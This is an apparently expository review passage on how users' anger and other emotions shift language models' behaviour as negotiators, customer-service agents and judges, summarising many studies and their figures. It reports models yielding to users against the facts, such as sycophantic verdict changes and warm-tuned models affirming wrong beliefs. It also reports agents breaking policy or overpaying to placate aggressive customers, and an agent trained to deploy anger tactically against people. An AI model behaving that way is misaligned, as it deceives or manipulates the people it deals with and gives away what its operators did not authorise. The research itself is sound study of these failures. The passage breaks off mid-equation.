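Researchers can measure in dollars how much a model concedes to an angry counterpart when it sells goods or handles refunds, whereas a model that comments on a user's conduct gives up nothing by taking the user's side. Most of these bargaining and refund tests use a second model to play the angry person. This lets researchers repeat a negotiation thousands of times, but it makes the results depend on how that model behaves when told to act angry.

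### Angry buyers who almost never buy

In the haggling study by Luca and colleagues, the 350 products ranged from $6 groceries to a $12.5 million property. The buyer and the seller each had one of six emotional states (anger, fear, sadness, surprise, happiness or neutral), which makes 36 pairs. The researchers tested every pair with five models and two budgets, and ran each case three times. The full design comes to 378,000 negotiations.

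In each round, the seller named a price, and the buyer accepted it, rejected the deal or kept bargaining. If the buyer had not decided by the last round, the talks ended in deadlock.

| Buyer's emotion | Agreed | Buyer rejected | Deadlock | Average rounds | Seller's concession slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.39% | 87.19% | 12.42% | 6.1 | 0.131 |
| Neutral | 15.33% | 56.94% | 27.73% | 10.6 | 0.063 |
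| Happy | 28.91% | 30.27% | 40.82% | 13.6 | 0.045 |

The slope is the average amount by which the seller lowered the price each round, relative to the retail price. By that measure, sellers conceded almost three times as fast to angry buyers as to happy ones. But angry buyers bought something in only about one in 256 negotiations, so they rarely benefited from the concessions.

The angry buyer agents were free to leave, and they ended most of the talks. In the human phone sale, where sellers took anger as a clue to the buyer's limit, a program kept the angry buyer negotiating until the experimenters stopped the talks. The 0.39% figure therefore mainly reflects how models act when told to be angry. It is weak evidence of how a seller would respond to a furious person who still wants the goods.

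The published deal rates also include the half of the negotiations in which the buyer's budget ruled out any valid deal. Even if every agreement came from the other half, angry buyers would have closed only 0.8% of the deals open to them, compared with 31% for neutral buyers and 58% for happy ones. Buyers in that other half could spend 20% more than the retail price, so the angry ones walked away from products they could have bought at full price.

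A high deal rate isn't purely a good sign either. Depending on the model, 0.35% to 1.80% of negotiations ended in a price above the buyer's budget, and 0.24% to 2.70% ended in a price below the seller's cost.

The anger prompt included an instruction to be firm, which is another possible cause of the failed deals, especially as buyers received the same wording about resisting discounts as sellers did. However, the version of the test that named only the emotion produced nearly the same deal rates, which averaged 0.4% for angry buyers, 15.2% for neutral ones and 28.9% for happy ones across the six seller emotions. The extra instruction therefore doesn't explain why angry buyers rarely reached a deal, but it might explain part of the difference in slopes, which Luca and colleagues report only for the full prompt.

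Each model also bargained with a copy of itself. This prevents a stronger model from out-bargaining a weaker one, but an angry GPT-4o-mini was tested only against a GPT-4o-mini seller. A copy's response to the first signs of anger may be unusually predictable, and newer models may respond differently from the five in the study.

### How short talks steepen the slope

The difference in slopes is harder to interpret than the difference in deal rates. If $p_0$ is the retail price, $p_t$ the seller's price after round $t$, and $T$ the number of rounds, the slope in dollars is

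$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_{t-1}-p_t) = \frac{p_0-p_T}{T}$$

All the prices in between cancel out, which leaves the total fall in price divided by the length of the talks.

Suppose a seller starts at $100, comes down to $60 in the first few rounds and then holds. If an angry buyer leaves after six rounds, the seller's average concession is about $6.70 a round. If a patient buyer stays for twelve, it is about $3.30. The average makes the seller look twice as generous to the angry buyer, even though both buyers got the same $40 reduction.

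Talks with angry buyers were less than half as long as talks with happy buyers, which could explain much of the result. As a rough check, multiplying each model's average slope by its average number of rounds gives an estimate of the total fall in price.

| Model | Slope, angry buyer | Slope, happy buyer | Total fall, angry buyer | Total fall, neutral buyer | Total fall, happy buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
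| GPT-3.5-Turbo | $91,000 | $42,000 | $0.68m | $0.37m | $0.58m |
| GPT-4o-mini | $238,000 | $77,000 | $0.98m | $1.10m | $0.90m |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $270,000 | $83,000 | $0.89m | $1.28m | $0.90m |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $171,000 | $67,000 | $0.91m | $0.81m | $0.94m |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $210,000 | $70,000 | $2.14m | $1.32m | $1.22m |

With Gemini, the slope was more than three times as steep for angry buyers as for happy ones, but the estimated total fall was almost the same. Claude showed a similar pattern. With GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, neutral buyers seem to have drawn the largest total concession. DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest exception, since its angry buyers drew a much larger estimated total concession. These estimates are approximate because they multiply averages, and the size of a concession may vary with the length of the talks. Still, they suggest that much of anger's apparent advantage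 comes from dividing the total concession by fewer rounds.

The dollar amounts are also a problem because the 30 real estate products, out of 350, probably dominate the average, while the 50 groceries barely affect it. A seller can lower a price by $200,000 a round only on something like a house.

The angry sellers give another reason to doubt that a steep slope shows a seller giving way to pressure. They were instructed to resist discounts, so their slope should have been one of the flattest if that were true, but it was 0.118, compared with 0.062 for neutral sellers.

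Luca and colleagues report average discounts from the retail price of 10.1% for happy buyers, 8.6% for neutral ones and 0.0% for angry ones. The 0.0% may not mean that angry buyers paid full price. If they had, the seller's margin over wholesale cost should have been largest with them, but the reported margin was smallest, at 2.2%. One possible explanation is that the averages count combinations with no deals as zeros. Either way, the study gives no sign that angry buyers saved money on the deals they closed.

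Fearful buyers show the trade-off between concessions and agreement more clearly. They got the largest average discount, 17.4%, but reached a deal only 3.5% of the time. If a failed negotiation saves the buyer nothing, their average saving was 0.6% of the retail price per attempt. Happy buyers got an average discount of only 10.1% but reached a deal 28.9% of the time, so they saved an average of 2.9% per attempt.

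### Insults, desperation and failed deals

An earlier study found a similar trade-off with hostile messages. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, had two copies of GPT-4 divide $100. One started with all the money, and the two could exchange proposals for up to eight rounds. If they didn't agree, both got nothing. In some games, the researchers told the player without the money to be cunning and to humiliate and insult its opponent.

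The insulting player got more than half the money in 82% of the games that had a winner, while a player with no such instructions almost never did. But its average payoff was about $49, roughly the same as the ordinary player's. The win rate excluded ties, including games in which both players got nothing. If the insulting player had averaged $65 in the games it settled, for example, an overall average of $49 would mean that about a quarter of its games ended without a deal.

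Begging was less risky than insults. When Bianchi and colleagues told the player to fake desperation, they reported that it won more often and that its payoff rose by up to about 20%. Neither instruction mentioned anger, and the insulting player was also told to be cunning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an emotion. The models date from 2023, and newer ones might respond differently. Still, the result fits Li and colleagues' finding that loneliness and distress softened a model's verdicts more than most other moods.

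A fixed instruction to be angry or desperate applies throughout a negotiation, whatever the other side does, whereas people can express anger at one offer and relax after the next. *EmoDistill* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to vary its emotions in this way, choosing one of 28 at each turn of a negotiation over matters such as a debt or a surgery schedule.

Long and colleagues first tested the emotions one at a time as fixed prompts in the debt negotiations. Several changed another model's ratings of the agent's bargaining, compared with a prompt that named no emotion. They argue that no single emotion is best throughout a negotiation. Fear might usefully convey urgency at one point but suggest weakness at another. The wording matters too, because an angry message might contain a credible refusal or an unjustified ultimatum.

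The reward they used to train the choice of emotion also accounts for something that the concession slope leaves out. In simplified form, it is

$$R = \sum_t w_t\left(\Delta_t^{\text{other}} - \Delta_t^{\text{own}}\right) \pm 2$$

where $\Delta_t^{\text{other}}$ is how far the other side moves toward the agent's target in turn $t$, and $\Delta_t^{\text{own}}$ is how far the agent retreats from it, both as shares of the initial gap. The weight $w_t$ is at most 1 and shrinks as the talks go on. The agent gains 2 points for an agreement and loses 2 for a breakdown.

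If anger gets the other side to close 60% of the gap but the talks then collapse, the agent scores at most 0.6 − 2 = −1.4. A calmer approach that gets the other side to close only 20% of the gap but leads to a deal scores at least 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, even if the agent closes the other 80% itself. Judged only by the other side's concession, the angry approach would look three times as good.

According to Long and colleagues, the trained model got better results than an untrained one in most settings, and removing the emotions made its results worse overall. This suggests that a model can bargain better against another model by choosing when to use emotional language. It doesn't show that anger was the emotion that helped, or that a person would respond the same way. If disputants start using such agents, a mediator might receive angry messages from a program that chose anger because it tends to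 work.

### Angry customers and unfinished tasks

A customer service agent usually has less freedom than a seller because it has to follow company policy. Anger could then lead to several quite different results.

Suppose the jersey came from a large shop, and the furious buyer complains to its chatbot. The shop's policy entitles him to a $75 refund if the listing was misleading. If it was accurate, the chatbot may offer up to $20 as a goodwill gesture. If the listing was misleading but the chatbot apologizes for so long that he gives up before it issues the refund, it has failed the task, and his anger has cost him money. If the listing was accurate, paying him $20 is a legitimate remedy, but paying him the full $75 because he threatens to make a scene breaks the policy.

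Even the $20 could be unfair if a calm customer with the same complaint would get only $5. The policy allows both amounts, so checking whether the chatbot followed it would not reveal the difference.

Most of the available tests measure whether tasks fail. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, had models carry out 89 booking tasks and 157 airline and retail tasks for simulated customers. Some customers cooperated throughout. Others became impatient when the agent reported a failure, or when it had all the information it needed but hadn't finished. They insulted it, threatened it or told it to hurry, became more likely to do so with each delay, and stayed cynical for the rest of the conversation. Both groups wanted the same bookings or changes.

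| Model | Bookings, cooperative | Bookings, impatient | Airline and retail, cooperative | Airline and retail, impatient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7% | 90.7% | 45.5% | 45.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 23.6% | 26.7% | 12.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.8% | 69.4% | 41.4% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.3% | 41.0% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6% | 47.5% | 21.8% | 17.8% |

Impatient customers got what they asked for less often in nine of the ten comparisons, though some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Shim and colleagues attribute much of this harm to apologies. Every model apologized far more to impatient customers, and each conversation allowed only 30 steps, so the apologies used up steps that the task needed. The delay could then make the customer even angrier. A chatbot in actual use might not have a step limit, but customers do eventually leave if a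 conversation takes too long.

Impatient customers hardly lowered GPT-4.1-mini's performance, perhaps partly because it provoked less anger. Customers in this simulation lose patience only after a failure or a delay, so an agent that works quickly faces fewer outbursts. Customers who chatted about unrelated topics lowered performance more on average than impatient ones, which suggests that much of the problem is distraction.

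A task counted as a success only if the company's database ended up exactly as it should, so an agent could fail by issuing an improper refund or by failing to issue a proper one. A lower success rate doesn't show which of these errors occurred.

*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) gives simulated customers a wider range of emotions. Its 580 tasks cover ten kinds of service, including banking, travel and telehealth, and the customers' emotions fall into five families, including anger. A customer who becomes too dissatisfied can end the conversation, and the agent then fails even if it would have finished the task later. The simulated customer thus partly determines the result, as the angry buyer does in the haggling study.

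Singh and colleagues tested the service agent GLM-5.3 with two different models playing the customers. It succeeded in 51.9% of attempts with one and 78.6% with the other. This 27-point gap is far larger than most of the effects of impatience that Shim and colleagues measured. The gap might come from differences in the two models' patience, clarity or way of expressing emotion.

Agents were also inconsistent. With the first set of customers, the best agent succeeded in 55.9% of attempts but succeeded in all three attempts on only 32.2% of the tasks. Singh and colleagues attribute such failures partly to the customers' emotions, but their main results include no unemotional customers for comparison, so the agents may have failed because the tasks were hard.

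When agents expressed empathy, they also tended to ask more follow-up questions in every group of models, and they often had lower success when the customer was cheerful or afraid. When the customer was sad, empathy sometimes went with slightly higher success. These are correlations, and an agent may ask more questions because a case is difficult. But together with the apologies, they suggest that a mediator could spend so much of a conversation responding to one party's feelings that it makes slow progress on the terms.

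### Goodwill payments

In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured money as well as success. They based their 2,500 complaints on public exchanges between customers and companies such as airlines, hotels and restaurants. A simulated customer first tells only part of the story and reveals more as the agent responds. The agent can offer a discretionary goodwill payment of up to $200.

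Agents often offered money when they had little information about the problem. Qwen3-32B did so in its first reply in 92% of conversations, when it had received on average less than a fifth of the relevant information. The rate was 63% for GPT-4o mini and 31% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Ng and colleagues think agents use an early payment as an easy way to close a complaint.

Much of the money that the agents paid early could be a reasonable remedy, even if they offered it too soon. When the agents had the whole story from the start, they handled the complaints better and paid moderately more. Most of them also paid more for serious complaints than for minor ones. GPT-5, for example, used an average of 21% of the limit for the least serious complaints and 30% for the most serious.

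Larger payments don't seem necessary for agreement. After Ng and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on examples of good complaint handling, its average payment fell from about $86 to $45, while the share of customers who accepted a resolution rose from 79% to 96%. In the haggling study, larger discounts sometimes came with fewer deals because price was the only thing to bargain over. Someone with a complaint may also want an explanation or a repair, which an agent can provide without paying more.

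Ng and colleagues also varied how customers communicated. They report that highly aggressive customers could push agents to accommodate them too much instead of handling the complaint appropriately, while passive customers left agents waiting for information. Of the service simulations, this one comes closest to showing that angry customers get more. But the styles differed in assertiveness as well as friendliness, so aggressive customers may have gained by insisting rather than by sounding angry. The scenarios also did not include full company policies, so an agent could be too generous without breaking a rule.

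A company can pay more or less for the same complaint depending on how the customer behaves. As the agent, GPT-5 paid an average of $36 when DeepSeek-V4-Pro played the customers and about $53 when GPT-5 played them. Repeated runs with the second set of customers usually differed by only a few dollars, so the gap is probably not chance. But changing the simulated customers changed the other six agents' average payments by at most about $4.

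### Refusing an angry user

Singh and colleagues report how often agents broke company policy with emotional customers. Stronger models generally did so less often, but their rates still reached about 67% for some emotions in telehealth and 91% in telecom. The violations the researchers discuss include unnecessary actions and actions the agent took without confirmation. An agent that changes a customer's phone plan without asking first breaks policy without giving the customer anything extra. The rates also can't show how much emotion contributed, because there were no calm customers for comparison.

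To find out whether anger leads agents to grant improper refunds, researchers would need to give the agents a written policy and record how much they refund calm and angry customers with the same complaint. Some of those customers should ask for more than the policy allows, as people trying to profit from a chatbot would.

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 213 scenarios, and in 64 of them a simulated user pressures the model, which is supposed to keep a boundary while calming the user down. All 15 models scored below zero on these scenarios, meaning the user ended up in a worse state than at the start. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −14.6 on them but +56.5 when it only had to comfort someone. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, some models refused rigidly and others gave long, polite answers that avoided the user's concern.

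The scores combine the user's negative emotion and the state of the relationship at the end of the conversation, so they don't measure whether models give in to angry users. On each scale, 0 is the starting point, +1 a realistic good outcome and −1 a clear breakdown. Zhu and colleagues average the two and multiply by 100.

Suppose the jersey buyer demands a refund that the policy forbids. His anger starts at 75 out of 100, with 30 as the good outcome and 95 as the breakdown. His trust starts at 15, with 50 as the good outcome and 0 as the breakdown. One chatbot refuses politely, and he ends with his anger at 80 and his trust at 20:

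$$\frac{1}{2}\left(-\frac{80-75}{95-75} + \frac{20-15}{50-15}\right) \approx -0.05$$

That is a score of about −5. Another chatbot pays him the $75. If this lowers his anger to 30 and raises his trust to 50, the chatbot scores the maximum of +100 despite breaking the policy. Some of the negative scores may therefore come from models that annoyed a user by correctly refusing.

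## Tests in which a model decides between opposing sides

If the jersey buyer and seller both put their case to a model acting as judge, any ruling that pleases one disappoints the other. Models tended to soften their verdicts on a user's own conduct, but here they have no single person to favor.

That only holds if the model weighs both accounts together. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes a test set of 1,591 pairs of Reddit posts in which the second post retells the conflict from the other party's perspective. A model that sides with whoever is speaking could clear both people if it read the posts separately. Models also seem to defer less to the user when the same prompt includes an opposing view. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that when a seemingly reliable source contradicted the user, models sided with the source more often than with the user.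 The effect may be smaller in a dispute because the opposing party is a less trustworthy source.

### One side or two

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested models as judges, sometimes with one side arguing and sometimes with both. They used 15 real appeals on which the human judges had disagreed, drawn from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland.

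In the one-sided test, each model first decided a case from the facts alone. Suttle and Lillis then gave it an argument for the side it had ruled against, either in a fresh prompt or as a user's reply to its first answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision 11% of the time with the fresh prompt and 55% with the user's reply. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, and they argue that hearing both sides largely removes it because the model no longer has a single user position to conform to. However, they didn't measure sycophancy separately in the two-sided test. Unlike Claude, GPT-5.1 changed its decision slightly less often with the user's reply (11%) than with the fresh prompt (17%).

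A model can respond to how well each side presents its case even when there is no user to please. In the two-sided test, four models wrote the arguments and 20 judge set-ups, some of which were the same model with more or less reasoning, picked the winners. The advocates argued for either party at random, so each would have won half the time if the writing made no difference. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to just over 90% of trials, depending on the judge.

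Judge models that favor some advocates over others aren't necessarily at fault, since good arguments ought to win more often. But the judge models consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The judge models may therefore have responded to features of the writing that the graduates thought unimportant. The graduates are an unreliable standard, however, since they agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs. None of the advocates were angry, but the result is consistent with a litigant's manner affecting the decision.

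### Statements to a simulated jury

Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, tested more emotional material on a simulated jury. The test, JuryBench, has 500 invented criminal cases written to be arguable either way. Each case has two versions of the defendant, one who fits common stereotypes and one who goes against them. Twenty models played 12 jurors of differing politics and chose a charge or an acquittal. They did this with and without a statement of about 15 sentences in which the defendant appealed for sympathy, justified the act, expressed remorse or combined several of these. The models made 432,000 decisions in total.

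A legal expert scored the severity of each possible verdict from 0 (not guilty) to 15. The statement made verdicts harsher on average for 15 of the 20 models and milder for the other five. Between 68% and 86% of verdicts stayed the same. The table shows results for a few of the models. Positive numbers mean harsher verdicts.

| Model | Average change in severity | Milder | Harsher | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
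| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.55 | 15.0% | 5.3% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | −0.33 | 14.1% | 9.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.11 | 8.8% | 9.0% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.39 | 7.9% | 13.7% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3 | +0.59 | 11.2% | 18.9% | 69.9% |

These are small shifts on a 15-point scale. Twelve Americans without legal training judged 25 of the cases and reacted much like the typical model. Their verdicts became 0.29 points harsher on average, and 70% didn't change.

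Judging by the models' explanations, statements backfired because some jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt, while others found the statement inconsistent or thought the defendant sounded privileged. These explanations may not reflect what changed the verdicts, but the human participants also gave remorse as their main reason for becoming harsher, and some said the statements sounded performed.

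The comparison doesn't isolate emotion, because the statements also contained arguments. In one case, a defendant facing a charge over a murder weapon said she had wanted to protect her family from retaliation. A juror played by Gemini 3 Flash then acquitted her, but may have done so because it accepted her defense. The instructions also differed, since only the jurors who read a statement were told to give it special consideration.

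### Emotion against background

To separate the influences, Wu had an expert rate each statement from 1 to 5 for emotional appeal ($p$) and for remorse ($q$). The match between juror and defendant, $M$, was the juror's political score multiplied by a score for how far the defendant's background should appeal to liberals or conservatives. Both scores ran from −5 (conservative) to +5 (liberal). A juror at +4 and a defendant at +3 therefore have a match of +12, while a juror at −4 and the same defendant have −12. Wu then fitted

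$$\text{reduction in severity} = \alpha + \beta_1 p + \beta_2 q + \beta_3 M$$

for each model, after putting the three measures on a common scale.

Whether the juror and defendant shared a background mattered more than emotion. In most models, a statement helped the defendant significantly more when their backgrounds matched, and a match did not significantly hurt the defendant in any model. Stronger emotional appeal went with milder verdicts in a modest majority of models but with harsher ones in others, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Remorse made no clear difference in half of the models. However, the prompt told jurors that their background might affect their decision, which probably exaggerated the effect of a match. A judge model with no assigned identity might not show this effect.

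Wu didn't test anger separately. Remorse had its own rating, but a single rating for emotional appeal covered sympathy, compassion, anger, fear and sadness, so anger can't be separated from distress. That rating also concerned the feelings a statement might stir in the jury, not the feelings the defendant expressed. A defendant who calmly described being beaten could score high by making jurors angry on her behalf, while one who shouted at them could score low.

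The test also did not compare more and less emotional versions of the same statement. A mother who feared for her child's life has both a moving story and a better defense, so either could explain a milder verdict.

### The same argument with more or less emotion

Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, rewrote arguments to change their emotional intensity while keeping their meaning. They collected 250 pairs of arguments in English and German, many from parliamentary debates. Both arguments in a pair took the same side of an issue, but one was emotional and the other plain. They then used GPT-4o to tone down the emotional one and add emotion to the plain one. Crowdworkers who checked a sample rated the content of the originals and rewrites as very similar (4.5 out of 5).

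People then said which argument in each pair was more convincing, before and after the changes. Emotion counted as helping if the emotional argument won at first but tied or lost once GPT-4o had toned it down, and as hurting if the argument lost at first but tied or won after the change.

Between 54% and 62% of people's judgments stayed the same, depending on the source of the arguments. In the parliamentary debates, emotion helped more often than it hurt, by about 8 percentage points on average. In a German collection on subjects such as health, law and finance, it hurt in 30% of comparisons and helped in 14%. Chen and Eger suggest that those subjects need more factual evidence. A dispute about the contents of a listing may be closer to those subjects than to a parliamentary debate.

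The 11 language models gave broadly similar results. About 48% to 68% of their judgments stayed the same, and in all but one model, emotion helped an argument more often than it hurt. But the models were little better than chance at predicting which arguments people would find more or less convincing after the change. When the prompt included a sample answer that mentioned a logical fallacy, emotion hurt more often than it helped in two models, GPT-3.5 and the smallest one. An instruction about how to treat emotion might likewise affect how a judge model responds to an angry litigant.

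Chen and Eger had no rewrites that kept the emotion the same, so some judgments probably changed only because the wording did. They also combined all emotions, which could hide an effect of anger. They cite Greschner and Klinger (2024), who found that joy and pride made arguments more convincing and anger made them less so. Both arguments took the same side, so nobody had to rule against anyone.

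### Why the order has to be swapped

One litigant has to be presented first, so Suttle and Lillis reran some trials with the parties and their arguments in the reverse order. This changed the winner in 11% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 58% with GPT-5-nano on its lowest reasoning setting. The rates for the other judges fell in between.

Part of this is a consistent preference for one position, found in eight of the 20 set-ups. Mistral Small ruled for the party presented first 35% of the time, while Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned on did so 58% of the time.

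Some of the reversals could also have happened without any change in order, because models sometimes answer the same prompt differently. If a model gives its usual answer to a case with probability $c$, two runs will disagree with probability

$$2c(1-c).$$

With no arguments to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two runs could disagree in up to 15% of trials. Reversing the order of the arguments changed 11% of its decisions, which may therefore be ordinary inconsistency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time without arguments, so two runs could disagree in at most 6% of trials, but reversing the order changed 18% of its decisions. The order seems to affect Claude's decisions, unless reading arguments makes it much less consistent.

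Suppose a researcher always presents an angry buyer first and a calm seller second. If the cases are evenly balanced and the judge is Qwen3-8B, the buyer might win 58% of the time even if his anger has no effect. With Mistral Small, he might win only 35%, and the researcher would conclude that anger hurts. Comparing him with a calm buyer who also goes first would avoid this mistake, but the result might apply only to the party who goes first. It is better to run the angry and calm versions in both orders and average the two differences:

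$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(w_{\text{angry, first}} - w_{\text{calm, first}}) + (w_{\text{angry, second}} - w_{\text{calm, second}})\big]$$

Here $w$ is the share of cases the buyer wins. Suppose the buyer's anger raises $w$ from 58% to 62% when he speaks first and from 42% to 50% when he speaks second. The average effect is 6 points, but the separate figures show that anger helps him more when he speaks second.

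Such a test also needs about 1,600 independent verdicts each for the angry buyer and the calm buyer to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect when cases are close to even.

### Compromises that lean

A judge or mediator can also favor one side within a compromise, which counting wins would not detect. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing roles at once, such as buyer and seller, without saying which should take priority. Another model labeled how each response handled the conflict and scored the response's position from −2 (fully one role) to +2 (fully the other).

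Of 4,348 responses labeled as compromises, 35% were away from the midpoint. For the buyer and seller roles, only 30% of compromises were at the midpoint, and 62% favored the buyer. When asked directly, the models acknowledged in 72% of responses that the roles conflicted, but they did so in only 22% of responses to ordinary tasks.

The roles were instructions to the model, so the result isn't evidence about how models treat real disputants. The midpoint isn't necessarily fair, because one side may have the better case. But the result shows why a test of anger should record the terms as well as the type of outcome. In the jersey dispute, refunds of $37.50 and $60 would both count as compromises, though the second costs the seller $22.50 more.

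It is also a reason to vary who is angry. If a model already leans toward buyers and only the buyer gets angry in the test, that lean could look like an effect of anger. Making the seller angry in half the cases would help separate the two.

### An angry litigant against a calm one

None of these studies set an angry litigant against a calm one with the same facts and arguments, so we don't know how a judge model would treat the anger. It might take anger as a sign of a real grievance, as people did with doubtful complaints, or as a sign of a weak case. The effect may also depend on whether the angry person is making a claim or answering one. In JuryBench, only the accused spoke. People who watched videos of an inquiry found speakers explaining a failure less truthful when they showed anger.

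Researchers would also need to test anger at the opponent separately from anger at the judge. When both litigants are angry, the effects might cancel out, or the model might side with whichever seems less hostile. AI mediators would need a separate matched test.

A model might also classify the same words as angry from one litigant but not from another. Rakshit and colleagues warn that automated tools could label some groups as "angry" and treat them unfairly, especially across cultures. To test for this, researchers would have to keep the messages identical and vary only the information the model gets about the writer.

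## Evidence from training experiments and from inside models

The phone sellers conceded to an angry buyer to protect a deal, and some service employees paid very angry customers more because they felt threatened. An AI mediator has no deal of its own to protect, and a shouting customer can't hurt it. If anger still changes its judgments, the cause is probably how developers trained it or what it infers from the anger.

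### Three possible explanations

One explanation is training that rewards approval. After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of its replies and then train it to produce more of what they prefer. Suppose a model can answer a furious jersey buyer in two ways, by telling him he misread the listing or by only sympathizing, and raters prefer the sympathetic reply 60% of the time. In a standard version of this training, the odds of that reply change as follows:

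$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are the shares of sympathetic replies before and after training, and $\beta$ limits how far the model may move from its starting point. With $\beta$ at 0.2, a model that sympathized 20% of the time before training would do so about 65% of the time afterward. Training thus turns a mild preference among raters into a strong habit, even if the model has no fear of anger.

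Models might also have learned appeasement from human text, in which shops apologize to angry customers and people comfort sad friends. A model trained to predict such text could continue the pattern even if no rater had rewarded it. But people often answer anger with more anger, as the eBay users did, so this explanation doesn't imply that every kind of anger will soften a reply.

The third explanation is that the model reads anger as evidence of a real grievance, as a service employee might with a doubtful complaint.

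The explanations predict different results:

| Test | Reward for approval | Appeasement in human text | Anger as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare a model before and after training on ratings | The effect appears or grows | The effect is already there | No clear prediction |
| Add documents that settle the facts | The effect remains | The effect remains | The effect nearly disappears |
| Make the anger unrelated to the dispute | The effect remains | The effect remains | No effect |
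| Report the anger in a third party's account | A weaker effect | A weaker effect | A similar effect |

The softened verdicts in the study by Li and colleagues fit seeking approval or appeasing the user better than treating the user's emotion as evidence, because a bad week has no bearing on who was at fault in a quarrel. But more than one of these explanations could apply to the same model.

### Making models warmer

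Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how learning a warmer style affects a model. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite all 3,667 of ChatGPT's replies to sound warmer while keeping the content the same. They then further trained (fine-tuned) five models on the rewritten replies.

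To check that the training had worked, the researchers used a score based on how much more likely a text is after words such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said." Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

The original and warm models then answered questions with known answers. Fine-tuning for warmth raised the error rate by 4.9 percentage points on trivia, 5.4 on conspiracy theories, 8.4 on common misconceptions and 8.6 on medicine. The average increase was 7.43 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which describes the worst combinations of model and prompt better than the typical result.

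Warm models did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only to 6.99 points.

Fine-tuning of any kind might have made the models less accurate, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of them on "cold" versions of the same replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm style therefore probably caused the loss of accuracy, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways too.

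The fine-tuning used no ratings from users, so the models became less accurate without being rewarded again for winning approval. That favors the explanation based on human text, in which warm language often goes with avoiding contradiction. But the new style could also have strengthened a habit that raters had rewarded during the developers' earlier training. Ibrahim and colleagues consider both causes possible.

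### What users' emotions added

In some versions of the test, the user also expressed happiness, sadness or anger, suggested a wrong answer, or did both. Sadness widened the gap in errors between warm and original models from 7.43 to 11.9 points, while anger had no statistically significant effect on the gap. The gap with anger was 7.86 points in an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025).

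Anger could have made both kinds of model worse and still left a similar gap between them. This can be checked using the accuracy figures in the earlier version. The table gives the error rates calculated from those figures, averaged over the five models.

| User's emotion | Original models, no belief stated | Warm models, no belief stated | Original models, wrong belief stated | Warm models, wrong belief stated |
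|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 25.4% | 23.5% | 32.1% |
| Happiness | 19.4% | 25.7% | 25.2% | 35.2% |
| Anger | 19.7% | 27.6% | 23.6% | 35.1% |
| Sadness | 19.3% | 30.6% | 24.2% | 38.9% |

When the user stated a wrong belief, anger barely changed the original models' error rate. It raised the warm models' error rate by 3 points, as much as happiness did and less than half as much as sadness did. Most of that increase came from one model, Qwen-32b, whose error rate rose by 9 points, while the other four rose by an average of 1.5 points.

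This resembles the pattern in the forum verdicts, where distress and loneliness softened models' judgments more than anger did. Comforting a sad person may make it hard to also correct them, whereas someone angry about incompetence might want to be told the right answer. The evidence explanation does not easily explain the result for sadness, since a user's sadness is not evidence that the Earth is flat.

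The angry statements were mostly about a situation or a topic, such as "This situation is infuriating." None attacked the model or an opponent, so the experiment doesn't test how a model responds to a disputant who is furious with either.

Companies that build mediators may instruct a model to be empathetic instead of fine-tuning it. When Ibrahim and colleagues tested this on three of the models, accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than with fine-tuning. In the figures from the earlier version, a warm instruction lowered Llama-70b's accuracy by 3.5 points when an angry user stated a wrong belief, but not when the user expressed no emotion. Qwen-32b lost about 10 points either way. An instruction to be warm could therefore make some models more responsive to anger, but one model's result is weak evidence for that.

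### Finding emotions inside Claude

Error rates show how a model responds to an emotional message but not what mechanism produces the response. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for that mechanism inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

They started with 171 words for emotions and had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each one, without using the word itself. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions:

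$$v_e = \bar{a}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171}\bar{a}_k$$

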